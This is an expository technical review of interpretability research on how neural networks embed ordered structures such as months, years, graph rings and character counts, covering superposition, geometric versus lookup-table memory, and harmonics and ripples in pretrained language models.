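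Most of the words that the network could reconstruct depended on the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to classify words in a model with 800 dimensions. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 words were in neither group, presumably because the network reconstructed most of them poorly.

These counts need careful interpretation because the definition does not require more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore propose dividing the number of recoverable features by the width. By this measure, the model has about 0.65 linearly readable words per dimension, or 5.7 if the non-linear group is included. Overlap between frequent words helps the model reconstruct them, but the count of 522 does not show that a linear decoder can read more words than the layer has dimensions.

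A single word can benefit from both mechanisms. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members had validation $R^2$ values above 0.5, yet the network hardly reconstructed them when each was the only word in the input. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias kept the output for "Beatles" near zero. "Christmas" was frequent enough for the network to give it an output of 0.2 without context, and related words such as "December" brought that output closer to 1.

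Layer width and weight decay changed the geometry as the norm argument predicts. With 200 dimensions, the embeddings formed clear clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The researchers identified the clusters in two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Two other mapping methods gave similar results. These maps show that related words are close together, but they don't show which eigenvectors an embedding keeps or how strongly.

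The geometry can also be clear even when reconstruction is poor. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still formed sensible clusters. The network used directions that many words share to place them near related words, before it had enough capacity to distinguish each word from its neighbours.

### Months and Roman numerals

Embeddings change from ordered to orthogonal at different widths for different groups of words. Prieto and colleagues followed the months and the first ten Roman numerals as they widened the layer. Both groups were ordered in narrow layers, but the months became almost orthogonal at a width where the numerals were still in order. This is likely because months occur more often in the text, so errors in reconstructing them add more to the loss and the network learns separate directions for them at a smaller width.

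To measure how much the members of a group overlap, the researchers took the square root of the summed squared off-diagonal entries of the group's Gram matrix. For a ring on which all months play the same role, this quantity has a simple meaning in terms of retained strengths. The sum of all squared entries is $\sum_k r_k^2$, and each diagonal entry equals the average strength $\bar{r}$, so

$$\sum_{i\neq j}G_{ij}^2 = \sum_k (r_k - \bar{r})^2 .$$

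The measure is zero when all waves are equally strong and grows as their strengths become more unequal, regardless of which waves are strongest. In the twelve-feature experiment with six dimensions, it is 1.7 for the linear autoencoder and 3.5 for the opposed pairs, although only the linear autoencoder shows the calendar order. Checking whether an overlap follows the calendar therefore requires plots or the strengths of individual waves. Prieto and colleagues plotted the months and numerals at two widths, and these plots support their account of the order in which the structures disappear.

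As the layer widens, the month embeddings approach equal strengths for all waves, whereas under truncation a wider layer would reveal more of the ring's structure. A language model with a very wide embedding could therefore represent frequent words well even if their embeddings showed little calendar order.

### Tied weights, word lists and the missing theory

All these autoencoders use the same weights to embed the features and to reconstruct them. In the linear case, this fixes the strengths, which with a separate decoder would also depend on the initial weights, as in deep linear networks. Overlap between embeddings also causes less error with a separate decoder. Shi and colleagues calculate that for $d$ uncorrelated features whose unit-length embeddings cover $m$ dimensions evenly, the best separate linear decoder has an error $d/m$ times smaller than the tied one. It is an open question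 how a separate decoder would affect the width at which circles turn into pairs.

The text experiment also simplifies language, because a bag of words omits word order and repetition. The network only has to report which words are present, whereas a language model predicts the next word. To get closer to language models, Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103 to report at each position which words had already appeared. With 768 dimensions for 16,000 words and some weight decay, the months again formed an ordered circle. The circle therefore does not require a bag of words as input, but the transformer still had to remember a list of words. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the original autoencoder arranged the days of the week in a circle.

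The linear part of the solution was stronger when each sample covered more text. Fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU autoencoder's output. The experimenter chooses the sample length, so the balance between the two kinds of superposition in this setting does not carry over directly to a language model.

No theory yet predicts when a network will switch from constructive interference to filtering. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that principal component analysis becomes the better strategy as correlations increase, and superposition as features become sparser. The ring shows that correlations that make some features almost mutually exclusive can also help opposed pairs.

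*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a theory of how width changes the solution when features are independent. It studied the ReLU autoencoder with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow layers represented some features and gave the others embeddings near zero, even though all were equally frequent. Above a critical width, the network represented every feature. Ignoring a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while the interference from representing it adds an amount that falls roughly as one over the width. Setting these amounts equal gives a critical width proportional to $\bar{E}\log(n/\bar{E})$ for $n$ features with $\bar{E}$ active on average, and the trained networks followed this prediction.

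The calculation treats the overlaps as random noise unrelated to the signal, so it cannot describe constructive interference. Guo and colleagues also measure the transition by the number of represented features, which they estimate from the lengths of the features' embeddings. This measure would not detect the change on the ring. The circle and the opposed pairs both give all twelve months equal lengths, so the number is 12 in either arrangement, even though the retained strength of the $k=2$ waves falls from 1 to 0.

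## Networks that memorise the edges of a graph

The autoencoders received several months at once, so every example covered a stretch of the ring. A network can also learn a graph one edge at a time. On the ring of months, each training example would then be a pair of tokens, such as "January February" or "January December", and the network would have to predict the second from the first. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks on such pairs from several graphs. Every pair contained adjacent nodes, but the learned embeddings often showed the shape of the whole graph.

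The networks had to store the edges in their weights, whereas Park and colleagues supplied their ring in the prompt. The tokens don't indicate which nodes are neighbours, so a network has to memorise each edge separately.

### A lookup table or a map

The usual account of how a network memorises such facts is a lookup table, or *associative memory*. Each node $u$ has a fixed embedding $\Phi(u)$, either random or orthogonal to the others, and a separate weight matrix holds the edges:

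$$\text{score of } v \text{ given } u = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(u,v)}\Phi(u)\Phi(v)^\top .$$

If the embeddings are orthogonal and have length one, the score is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. These embeddings contain no information about the graph, and every mode has the same retained strength.

In a *geometric memory*, the embeddings themselves store the edges. In the simplest version, the score for nodes $u$ and $v$ is the inner product $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, so the table of scores is the Gram matrix. Nodes two or three steps apart then get intermediate scores, although they never appeared together in training.

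Some embeddings lie between these extremes. Suppose each edge has its own dimension, with a 1 for the two nodes it joins and a 0 for all others. On the ring of twelve, the inner products then form the table $S = 4I - L$, in which only neighbours are similar, so these embeddings store only local information. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that a three-dimensional plot could still show them as a ring, because the plotting method can add global structure. They therefore also compared the cosine similarities of all pairs of nodes and measured how much of each eigenvector the embeddings contained.

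### Following a path in one step

The difference matters for tasks that combine several edges. In a *path-star graph*, many paths of equal length start from one central node. Given the last node of a path, the network must name the path's first node after the centre. With a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back one node at a time. Learning this from the final answer alone should be very hard, because a partly correct chain of lookups does not lower the loss.

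Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained 12-layer Transformers on the edges, in both directions, of graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. They also trained them on the first node of three quarters of the paths. On the remaining paths, the networks correctly named the first node far more often than chance, and in some cases always. Networks with the Mamba architecture, which carries information along a text without attention, did too.

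The smoothest modes of the graph explain why this can work. Apart from the constant mode, they grow steadily in magnitude from the centre along each path, with a different sign or size on different paths, so the embeddings of all nodes on one path point in the same direction. To find the first node, the network only has to choose the centre's neighbour whose embedding best matches that of the last node. In the trained networks, the embeddings of a path's first and last nodes were more similar to each other than to those of other paths.

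However, a star with 10,000 paths has 9,999 smoothest modes, all with the same eigenvalue, while the embeddings had several hundred dimensions. These large graphs are therefore not evidence that truncation happens without a bottleneck. To study the effect of width separately, the researchers used small graphs: a star with four paths, a 4 × 4 grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two pieces.

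### Two dimensions out of a hundred

The simplest network in these experiments had only an embedding layer and an output layer, which shared weights. It resembles Node2Vec, a method for embedding graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues gave it 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, and trained it for 2,000 steps without regularisation. The loss was *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct next token. This is also the standard loss for language models.

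The network kept only a few of the smoothest modes. For the ring and the grid, the embeddings became two-dimensional. This preference was stronger than expected from the graph's eigenvalues, since those of the next modes are only slightly lower than those of the first pair. By contrast, a two-layer network trained with squared error eventually learns every mode it has room for.

To see what happens during training, let $V$ hold one node's embedding per row, so that $G = VV^\top$. The matrix $T$ holds the correct probabilities, which on the ring are ½ for each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. The network's own probabilities are

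$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{G_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{G_{il}}} .$$

Gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$ then follows

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \eta\,C(t)\,V(t), \qquad C = (T - P) + (T - P)^\top .$$

The terms with $T$ pull each node towards its neighbours, while the terms with $P$ push it away from the nodes the network currently predicts, including itself. Training stops when $CV = 0$. $C$ cannot become zero everywhere, because each node would then need a probability of exactly zero of following itself, which a softmax cannot produce. Instead, in the experiments, the faster modes faded from $V$, and the modes that remained in $V$ entered the null space of $C$, meaning that $C$ maps them to zero.

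On the ring, we can follow this mode by mode. Suppose the sine and cosine of each pair start with equal strength. Shifting all nodes by one place then leaves $G$ and $P$ unchanged, so both have the waves as eigenvectors throughout training. If $p_k$ is the eigenvalue of $P$ for wave $k$, the retained strength follows

$$\frac{dr_k}{dt} = 4\eta\,(a_k - p_k)\,r_k, \qquad a_k = \cos\frac{2\pi k}{12} .$$

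A wave grows while the network's probabilities contain too little of it and shrinks while they contain too much. If only the circle is left, its strength stops changing at $p_1 = a_1 = 0.87$, where each embedding has a squared length of 4.07. The table shows how this circle affects the other waves.

| Waves $k$ | Correct amount $a_k$ | Amount in the circle's predictions $p_k$ | Difference $a_k - p_k$ |
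|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.13 | −0.63 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.05 | −0.92 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.03 | −1.03 |

The predictions contain a $k=2$ wave even though the embedding does not, because the exponential in the softmax turns a pure circle into a mixture of harmonics. The predictions contain slightly more of this wave than the correct answers do, so adding it to the embedding would raise the loss. Faster waves would raise the loss more steeply, so all of these waves disappear. The constant mode neither grows nor shrinks, since adding the same number to all scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a ring of 15 nodes, the difference at $k=2$ (correct answers minus predictions) is −0.03, so the $k=2$ wave also disappears, but more slowly.

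The order of events depends on the initial weights. If the embeddings start short, $P$ is nearly uniform and $p_k$ is close to zero for all waves except the constant. The $k=2$ pair then grows at first and fades only after the circle has become strong enough to supply that wave itself. A snapshot from early in training would show two harmonics, although the finished network has one.

The circle also has the lowest loss of any tied embedding on the ring, whatever the width. *Ergodic Limits, Relaxations, and Geometric Properties of Random Walk Node Embeddings* (2021) rewrote a related problem in terms of the Gram matrix $G$. With at least as many dimensions as nodes, the only constraint on $G$ is that it has no negative eigenvalues. Because the cross-entropy loss is convex in $G$, a Gram matrix has the lowest possible loss if $a_k - p_k$ is zero for every mode it contains and not positive for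 any other mode. The circle meets both conditions.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues say the truncation arises without a bottleneck, regularisation or supervision about distant nodes, and the calculation is consistent with all three claims. But it also suggests that tying the weights is itself a constraint. With tied weights, a node's score with itself is its squared length, which cannot be small if its scores with its neighbours are large. At the best circle, the network therefore gives 41% probability to its input node, 24% to each neighbour and 5% to each node two steps away. The embedding with one dimension per edge would also fit into 100 dimensions, but even at its best scale it gives each neighbour only 12.5%.

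Without this constraint, the weights need not converge. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's language model, which has separate embeddings for contexts and words, the embeddings converge only in direction. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) found that cross-entropy in such models favours a score matrix with a small sum of singular values, which encourages low rank.

### What the general argument still lacks

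For graphs other than the ring, Noroozizadeh and colleagues proved the equation for $dV/dt$, but most of the rest of their argument is based on observation. They found that $P + P^\top$ and $VV^\top$ kept approximately the same eigenvectors throughout training. This follows from symmetry on the ring, but it is surprising on an irregular graph because the softmax acts on each row separately and would not obviously preserve eigenvectors. The researchers state that they do not have even an intuitive proof.

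The rest of their argument depends on this observation. They assume that the initial embeddings are long and nearly orthogonal, so $P$ starts close to the identity. $C$ then starts close to the negative of a graph Laplacian, and all its eigenvalues except the one for the constant mode are negative. Every other mode shrinks, and the most jagged ones shrink fastest. As the embeddings begin to overlap, the network gives less probability to the node itself, and the eigenvalues of $C$ rise towards zero. The eigenvalues of the smoothest modes start closest to zero and usually reach it first, at which point these modes stop shrinking.

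It is plausible but unproved that they reach zero first, since an eigenvalue could start close to zero and approach it slowly. The bounds on the eigenvalues also assume that all nodes have roughly equal degree and all embeddings roughly equal length. The paper leaves open what exactly the network converges to and how quickly.

On irregular graphs, the constant mode's eigenvalue in $C$ can lie slightly above zero. The mode then grows slowly, and very long training could place all nodes at nearly the same point, so one might have to stop early. Longer training removes fast modes here, but it adds them in the approximation of word2vec by Karkada and colleagues, where the purpose of early stopping is to keep them out.

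### Why not a lookup table?

A deeper network can instead leave the embeddings unchanged and store the edges in a layer between them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four explanations of why such networks nevertheless develop a geometry.

Networks trained to find paths may learn about distant nodes only because the task requires it. To rule this out, networks were also trained on the edges alone. On the large stars, the first and last nodes of a path were still more similar than nodes of different paths, and this pattern was much stronger in the Mamba networks than in the Transformers. Further training on path finding then brought high accuracy on new paths, which suggests that the useful structure was already in place. This evidence is less convincing than the similarities because the accuracy soon fell with more training.

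A second possibility is that the network has no room for a lookup table. According to a result by Nichani and colleagues, a layer with $m^2$ weights can store about $m^2$ associations between fixed $m$-dimensional embeddings. The standard Transformer has width 384, which gives a capacity of about 147,000 associations, and the largest star in the main result has about 100,000 directed edges. This comparison is rough because *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) restates the condition with logarithmic factors.

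In a more direct test on the small graphs, the researchers froze the embeddings at their random initial values and trained only the layer in between. The network could then memorise every edge with a lookup table, even though the same architecture formed a geometry when all its weights were free. Explicit regularisation was not the reason for the geometry either, since a ring embedded in 512 dimensions kept its global structure without weight decay or dropout. To check that the embeddings held the edges, the researchers reduced the middle layer to one factor per eigenvector, which removed all connections between different eigenvectors. Every neighbour still scored at least 7.87 higher than every non-neighbour.

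Gradient descent might also find the geometry sooner than the lookup table. In fact it finds the table almost immediately. Suppose the loss is simply the negative sum of the scores of all correct pairs. Its gradient with respect to $W$ is then

$$-\sum_{(u,v)}\Phi(u)\Phi(v)^\top,$$

so a single step from zero produces the complete table. With cross-entropy, 512 dimensions and frozen embeddings, networks memorised each small graph within two steps. When the embeddings could change, the geometry took about 100 steps to form in the paper's main example and about 200 in its extended plots.

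The smooth structure therefore appears late in this experiment, whereas a deep linear network learns the smooth modes of the ring first. The two results are compatible because learning a lookup table changes only one matrix, which picks up all the modes together. The embeddings change later, when the network no longer needs them to fit the edges.

The timings are only roughly comparable. The lookup table formed in two steps at a learning rate of 0.1, where the geometry did not form at all. The geometry took about 200 steps at rates of 0.01 and 0.001. The table also took far longer in narrower networks, about 500 steps for the small star and the grid with 32 dimensions. The two timings also come from separate networks, one with frozen embeddings and one without. They show that the table is easier to find, but not directly that a network with free embeddings builds the table first and replaces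 it later. For that, the paper relies on earlier studies in which Transformers memorised facts long before they could combine them.

The last explanation, that a geometry describes the data more briefly than a lookup table, may hold for dense graphs, because a lookup table grows with the number of edges and an embedding with the number of nodes. But a ring has as many edges as nodes. For a ring of twelve nodes, listing one neighbour for each node takes $12\log_2 12 \approx 43$ bits, while placing the nodes in two dimensions, with six possible positions along each, takes $2 \times 12\log_2 6 \approx 62$ bits.

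The size of the weights does not favour the circle either. Suppose every neighbour of a node must score at least 1 higher than every non-neighbour, not counting the node itself. With one-hot embeddings, the table for both directions has a squared norm of 24. A circle needs a squared length of 2.73 per node, or 33 in total. The table's figure excludes its fixed embeddings, so the comparison depends on whether they should be counted. Noroozizadeh and colleagues concluded that, for sparse graphs, the two kinds of memory differ by at most a factor of about two in either measure, which is too little to explain a consistent preference.

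They also considered an explanation from matrix completion, where gradient descent on a product of matrices tends to fill in a table's missing entries with a low-rank pattern. But memorising edges leaves no entries missing, since the data determine which pairs are neighbours. They add that this does not fully rule out the explanation, because the data fix only the probabilities and leave some freedom in the scores.

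None of these tests rules out a subtler preference, such as one for solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change. The researchers say that their arguments are informal and that the cause remains unknown. Their analysis of the tied model cannot identify the cause, because that model has no middle layer that would allow an ordinary lookup table as an alternative solution.

### Neighbours on opposite sides

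Deeper networks, and networks with separate input and output embeddings, sometimes place neighbouring nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together, so a plot of a ring zigzags. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace this to the negative eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix $A$. On the ring of twelve, the eigenvalue for wave $k$ is $2\cos(2\pi k/12)$. Giving every node a *self-edge*, a training pair that repeats the same node, adds 1 to every eigenvalue.

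| Waves $k$ | Eigenvalue of $A$ | With self-edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| 6 | −2 | −1 |

A tied two-layer model cannot represent a negative eigenvalue. A network with separate embeddings can, by giving a wave opposite signs at the input and the output. A deeper network can keep the embeddings tied and put the minus sign in its middle layer. In both cases, the strength of a wave in the embedding depends on the magnitude of its eigenvalue, not its sign, so the circle at $k=1$ and the jagged waves at $k=5$ are equally strong, and the alternating wave at $k=6$ is as strong as the constant.

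Negative modes reduce the loss by lowering each node's score with itself. A model with only positive modes makes these scores high, which raises the loss because no node follows itself in the training data. The tied network, for example, assigned 41% of the probability to the node it had just received.

A balanced two-layer network that fits $A$ with squared error gives a rough idea of the resulting embedding. Its retained strengths are the absolute eigenvalues of $A$. If the network is wide enough, neighbours are exactly orthogonal, and nodes two steps apart have a cosine similarity of 0.37. With self-edges, the similarity rises to 0.44 for neighbours and falls to 0.20 for nodes two steps apart. The Transformer with separate embeddings that Noroozizadeh and colleagues plotted showed the first of these patterns, with very low or negative similarities between neighbours.

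If the same network has only four dimensions, it keeps the constant and the alternating wave, and fills the other two dimensions with any combination of the $k=1$ and $k=5$ modes. With self-edges, it keeps the constant, both $k=1$ modes and one dimension of the $k=2$ pair. The first selection is distorted compared with the smoothest modes of the ring, but both selections follow the Eckart–Young theorem.

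Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested self-edges on the ring of 15, where the most jagged pair of modes has an eigenvalue of −1.96 and the circle pair has an eigenvalue of 1.83. The network had a middle layer, tied 512-dimensional embeddings, and no weight decay or dropout. Without self-edges, its similarities zigzagged and its embeddings contained much of the jagged modes. With self-edges, the similarities changed smoothly around the ring and the slow waves dominated. This fits the calculation, since self-edges change the two eigenvalues to −0.96 and 2.83. Adding self-edges therefore changed which modes stood out, even though they contain no information about which nodes are adjacent.

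The researchers suggest that the same effect explains why identity statements help with two-step reasoning. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a Transformer that had learned to get from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, but could not get from $a$ to $c$ for new combinations until the training data also contained pairs of $b$ with itself. The paper attributes this to the original task, which does not require the network to treat $b$ as an input and $b$ as an output as the same thing. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified model and training procedure, that the identity examples are necessary and that they align the representations of the linked entities.

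On the ring, these explanations describe the same change. Without self-edges, a node's input and output embeddings in the squared-error network are orthogonal, because the negative modes cancel the positive ones. With self-edges, their cosine similarity is 0.71. It is less certain that the explanations describe the same change in the two-step tasks, because the facts in those tasks run in one direction and need not form a graph with strong negative modes.

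### Transformers between map and table

Even without zigzags, the Transformers' geometry was less regular than the tied two-layer model's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a Transformer has the same bias toward smooth modes, but mixes the resulting geometry with some lookup storage. If so, a change in training or architecture might make its memory more geometric and help it combine facts.

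Experiments on the ring of 15 confirm that the balance can shift. With initial embeddings drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, the network with a middle layer formed a geometry. With a standard deviation of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, its embeddings stayed orthogonal, every mode had about the same strength, and the test that removes connections between eigenvectors from the middle layer gave a margin of −0.75. With the same large initial embeddings, a higher learning rate or strong weight decay produced more geometry. Dropout with a slightly higher learning rate had a similar but weaker effect.

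This resembles the difference between lazy and rich training in linear networks. The researchers are cautious about the comparison because building a lookup table requires the middle layer to change a great deal, which lazy training does not.

The conjecture is hard to test with retained strengths alone. A lookup table produces equal strengths for all modes, but the autoencoder with twelve dimensions for twelve months did too, and it contained no lookup table. The researchers say they do not know how to distinguish the two kinds of storage in a network with many layers.

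Freezing the embeddings is one way to separate them. A large Transformer with frozen embeddings failed to learn the path-star task even after 50,000 passes through the data. This suggests that lookups alone do not combine easily, but only if the frozen network still memorises the edges. *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026), a partial reproduction on a much smaller star, reported that the frozen network learned only 0.5% of the edges, so its failure to find paths is not evidence about how easily lookups combine.

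A later study, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), found that embeddings can store facts without any graph to make them smooth. The researchers trained one-layer Transformers on several relations that each paired subjects with attributes at random. Each subject's embedding became a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and a small network after the attention layer selected the requested attribute. When the researchers gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the same network worked unchanged for entirely new facts, so it had not stored the old ones.

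They also proved that the embedding dimension only needs to grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, whereas a lookup table needs a number of weights proportional to the number of facts. Limited capacity could therefore lead a network to store this kind of data in the embeddings, but it does not explain the rings and stars. Because the facts are random, the result concerns where a network stores them and does not predict that it will favour smooth modes.

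The evidence for smooth modes comes from artificial graphs and from small or medium-sized Transformers trained from scratch. In ordinary text, names can span several tokens and the same relation can be expressed in many ways, so it is unclear how far the results apply to large language models.

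## Circles and ripples in pretrained language models

Noroozizadeh and colleagues chose the graphs their networks memorised, but a pretrained language model learns from ordinary text, where the calendar is one of many patterns that must share the same dimensions. Even so, several studies have found circles for months and curves for years in these models. The circles show that the slowest waves are present. They are much weaker evidence about the faster ones, although a model with thousands of dimensions per token has ample room for all eleven non-constant modes of the months.

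### Months, years and places

In 2025, Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent weekdays and months as circles. They isolated each concept with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley applied the same procedure to layer 8 of Mistral 7B in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) and added a third principal component to the plots. The weekday and month loops both bend up and down along this third dimension.

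Modell and colleagues call this geometric distortion, but truncation alone can also produce a bent loop. Suppose the first two coordinates of a month are $x = \cos\theta$ and $y = \sin\theta$, and the third is $\cos 2\theta$, one of the $k=2$ pair. Since $\cos 2\theta = x^2 - y^2$, the months lie on a saddle. Karkada and colleagues plotted this saddle and identified its third dimension as the second harmonic. Whether a bent loop departs from the spectral account depends on the size of the $k=2$ wave relative to the circle, which is hard to judge by eye.

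Modell and colleagues directly measured the order of the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and ranked the points by their distance from 1900 along these links. The ranking matched the true order almost perfectly (Spearman correlation above 0.99, Kendall correlation 0.97), which confirms that neighbouring years lie close together. But a rank correlation does not depend on how much the curve bends between 1900 and 1999, so it does not show which harmonics the model kept.

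Their theory of distance has a similar limit. They prove that if cosine similarity depends smoothly on the distance between nearby concepts, then length along the curve is proportional to length in the concept, so each month is an equally long step. But on a symmetric ring, steps are equal whatever the strengths of the waves, so we cannot tell from equal steps which waves the model kept.

Karkada and colleagues tested the strengths more directly, because their theory predicts the whole curve. They estimated its parameters from co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia and compared the result with Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with 2,304 dimensions per token. They took Gemma's activations at the last token of short prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The predicted and observed curves looked alike for both months and years, although the prediction used no information from Gemma.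 However, the researchers compared the curves by eye, and their theory describes word embeddings learned only from pairs of words.

Gemma can also use context to separate a word's meanings, which a fixed word embedding cannot do. When the prompt contained only the name of a month, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer. With the words "The month of the year is" in front, its deviation faded from layer to layer, and the circle became rounder. An extra vector that belongs to one month alone is a spike on the ring. If it is at right angles to the calendar waves, it adds one twelfth of its squared length to the strength of every mode, on average. Removing the verb meaning of "May" therefore weakens all modes by the same amount, which is a larger fraction of the fast modes' strength because those are weaker. Karkada and colleagues leave a theory of this process to future work.

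The way a model splits text into tokens also creates patterns. Gemma splits years into single digits, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar representations. Between 1700 and 2020, a pattern that repeats every century completes 3.2 waves, and one that repeats every decade completes 32. Both patterns can strengthen fast modes that the co-occurrence theory predicts will be weak. For the US states, the strongest pattern in Gemma separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the others. Karkada and colleagues left this pattern out of their plots. The next strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, as they did in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces embeddings of whole texts.

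Concepts other than time, such as colour, can also form these loops. In an OpenAI text-embedding model with 3,072 dimensions, Modell and colleagues found colour names arranged roughly in the order of the colour wheel.

### Ripples and ringing

The curves bend through more dimensions than a circle or a line needs, and researchers often call these bends *ripples*. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of them. It investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters already in the current line, although it receives only tokens.

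They averaged the activations after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. A linear probe predicted the count from the previous layer's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. The curve looked like a helix in the first three components.

These six dimensions affect what the model writes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that lies in these dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. Removing that part greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and hardly affected it otherwise.

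Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts an orthogonal direction would use too many dimensions, and a single direction would not separate the counts well enough. A curve that winds through a few dimensions uses little capacity while keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable. Modell and colleagues give a related reason. The next layer of a network begins with linear operations, which can compute more functions of a quantity when the curve representing it bends through more dimensions.

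Karkada and colleagues explain ripples as the higher harmonics of the concept. The two explanations are compatible, because a curve in a few dimensions can keep some harmonics and lack others. The table uses the ring of months to show what the harmonics contribute. It gives the cosine similarity between two months, after subtracting the average month, for four sets of waves.

| Months apart | Circle only | $k=1$ to 3, equal strengths | $k=1$ to 3, exponential strengths | All modes, equal strengths |
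|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.60 | −0.09 |

Adding the second and third harmonics at full strength separates neighbouring months. Their similarity drops from 0.87 to 0.46, so the squared distance between them is four times as large. However, the similarity no longer falls steadily as the months get further apart. It is negative at three months, rises to zero at four and falls again after that. This is *ringing*, which is familiar from Fourier series that are cut off too early. The missing waves, from $k=4$ to $k=6$, would cancel the rise, as the last column shows.

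With the exponential strengths of Karkada and colleagues' theory at $\sigma = 1$, the same waves are missing but there is no ringing, because those waves would have been weak anyway. The curve still bends through six dimensions. Ripples are therefore evidence that a model has kept some higher harmonics, but they do not by themselves prove that it was short of dimensions. Ringing suggests that the model lacks other harmonics that a sharp similarity would require.

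Claude 3.5 Haiku shows signs of ringing. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 classifiers, one to detect each count, and recorded how each responded to all the counts. Every classifier responded most strongly near its own count, with two faint bands of response on each side. They report that the ringing is optimal in a simple physical model. The Eckart–Young theorem gives a basic version of the same idea. If each count in a similarity table is similar only to its close neighbours, the table's best six-dimensional approximation keeps the six strongest waves and rings because it omits the others.

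Pure waves can only be approximate here. Gurnee and colleagues found ten sparse features that each respond to a range of counts, and these ranges are wider for higher counts. So counts of 140 and 145 are harder to tell apart than 10 and 15. A suitable graph would have heavier edges between high counts, so its modes would change more slowly there.

Not all ordered quantities produce such curves. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Clean one-dimensional curves appeared when the model could compute the quantity from the current token. When the model had to combine information from several positions or derive the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations used more dimensions or had no coherent shape.

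### Graphs that exist only in the prompt

The graphs for months and years come from the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing a new graph in the prompt. Park and colleagues arranged common, unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a ring of 10 nodes, a 4 × 4 grid and a hexagonal lattice of 30 nodes. The prompt described the graph only through random pairs of neighbouring words for the ring, and through a random walk from word to word for the other two.

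Besides Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tested its instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.2-1B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens. As the prompt grew, the Dirichlet energy fell in all the models, and shortly after it reached its minimum, the probability the models assigned to valid next words began to rise quickly. Copying neighbours already seen in the prompt would have produced a different learning curve. The energy also fell when the researchers standardised the representations, so the representations had not merely collapsed to a single point, although these measurements were noisier.

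If the energy is as low as possible, the leading principal components should be the smoothest modes of the graph. The table shows how closely the two matched in Llama-3.1-8B. It also gives the results of an experiment in which Park and colleagues changed only the leading components of the last word's activation to match those of another word. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

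| Graph | Cosine of first two components with the smoothest modes | Valid prediction, no change | Two components changed | Three components changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.942 and 0.930 | 20% | 61% | 77% |
| Square grid | 0.950 and 0.954 | 17% | 57% | 68% |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 and 0.755 | 7% | 30% | 42% |

The third component improved the predictions on every graph, so the model's output depends on more than the two modes in the plots. On a ring or a square grid, the two smoothest modes have the same eigenvalue, so a 45-degree rotation would lower each cosine to 0.71 without changing the plane the modes span.

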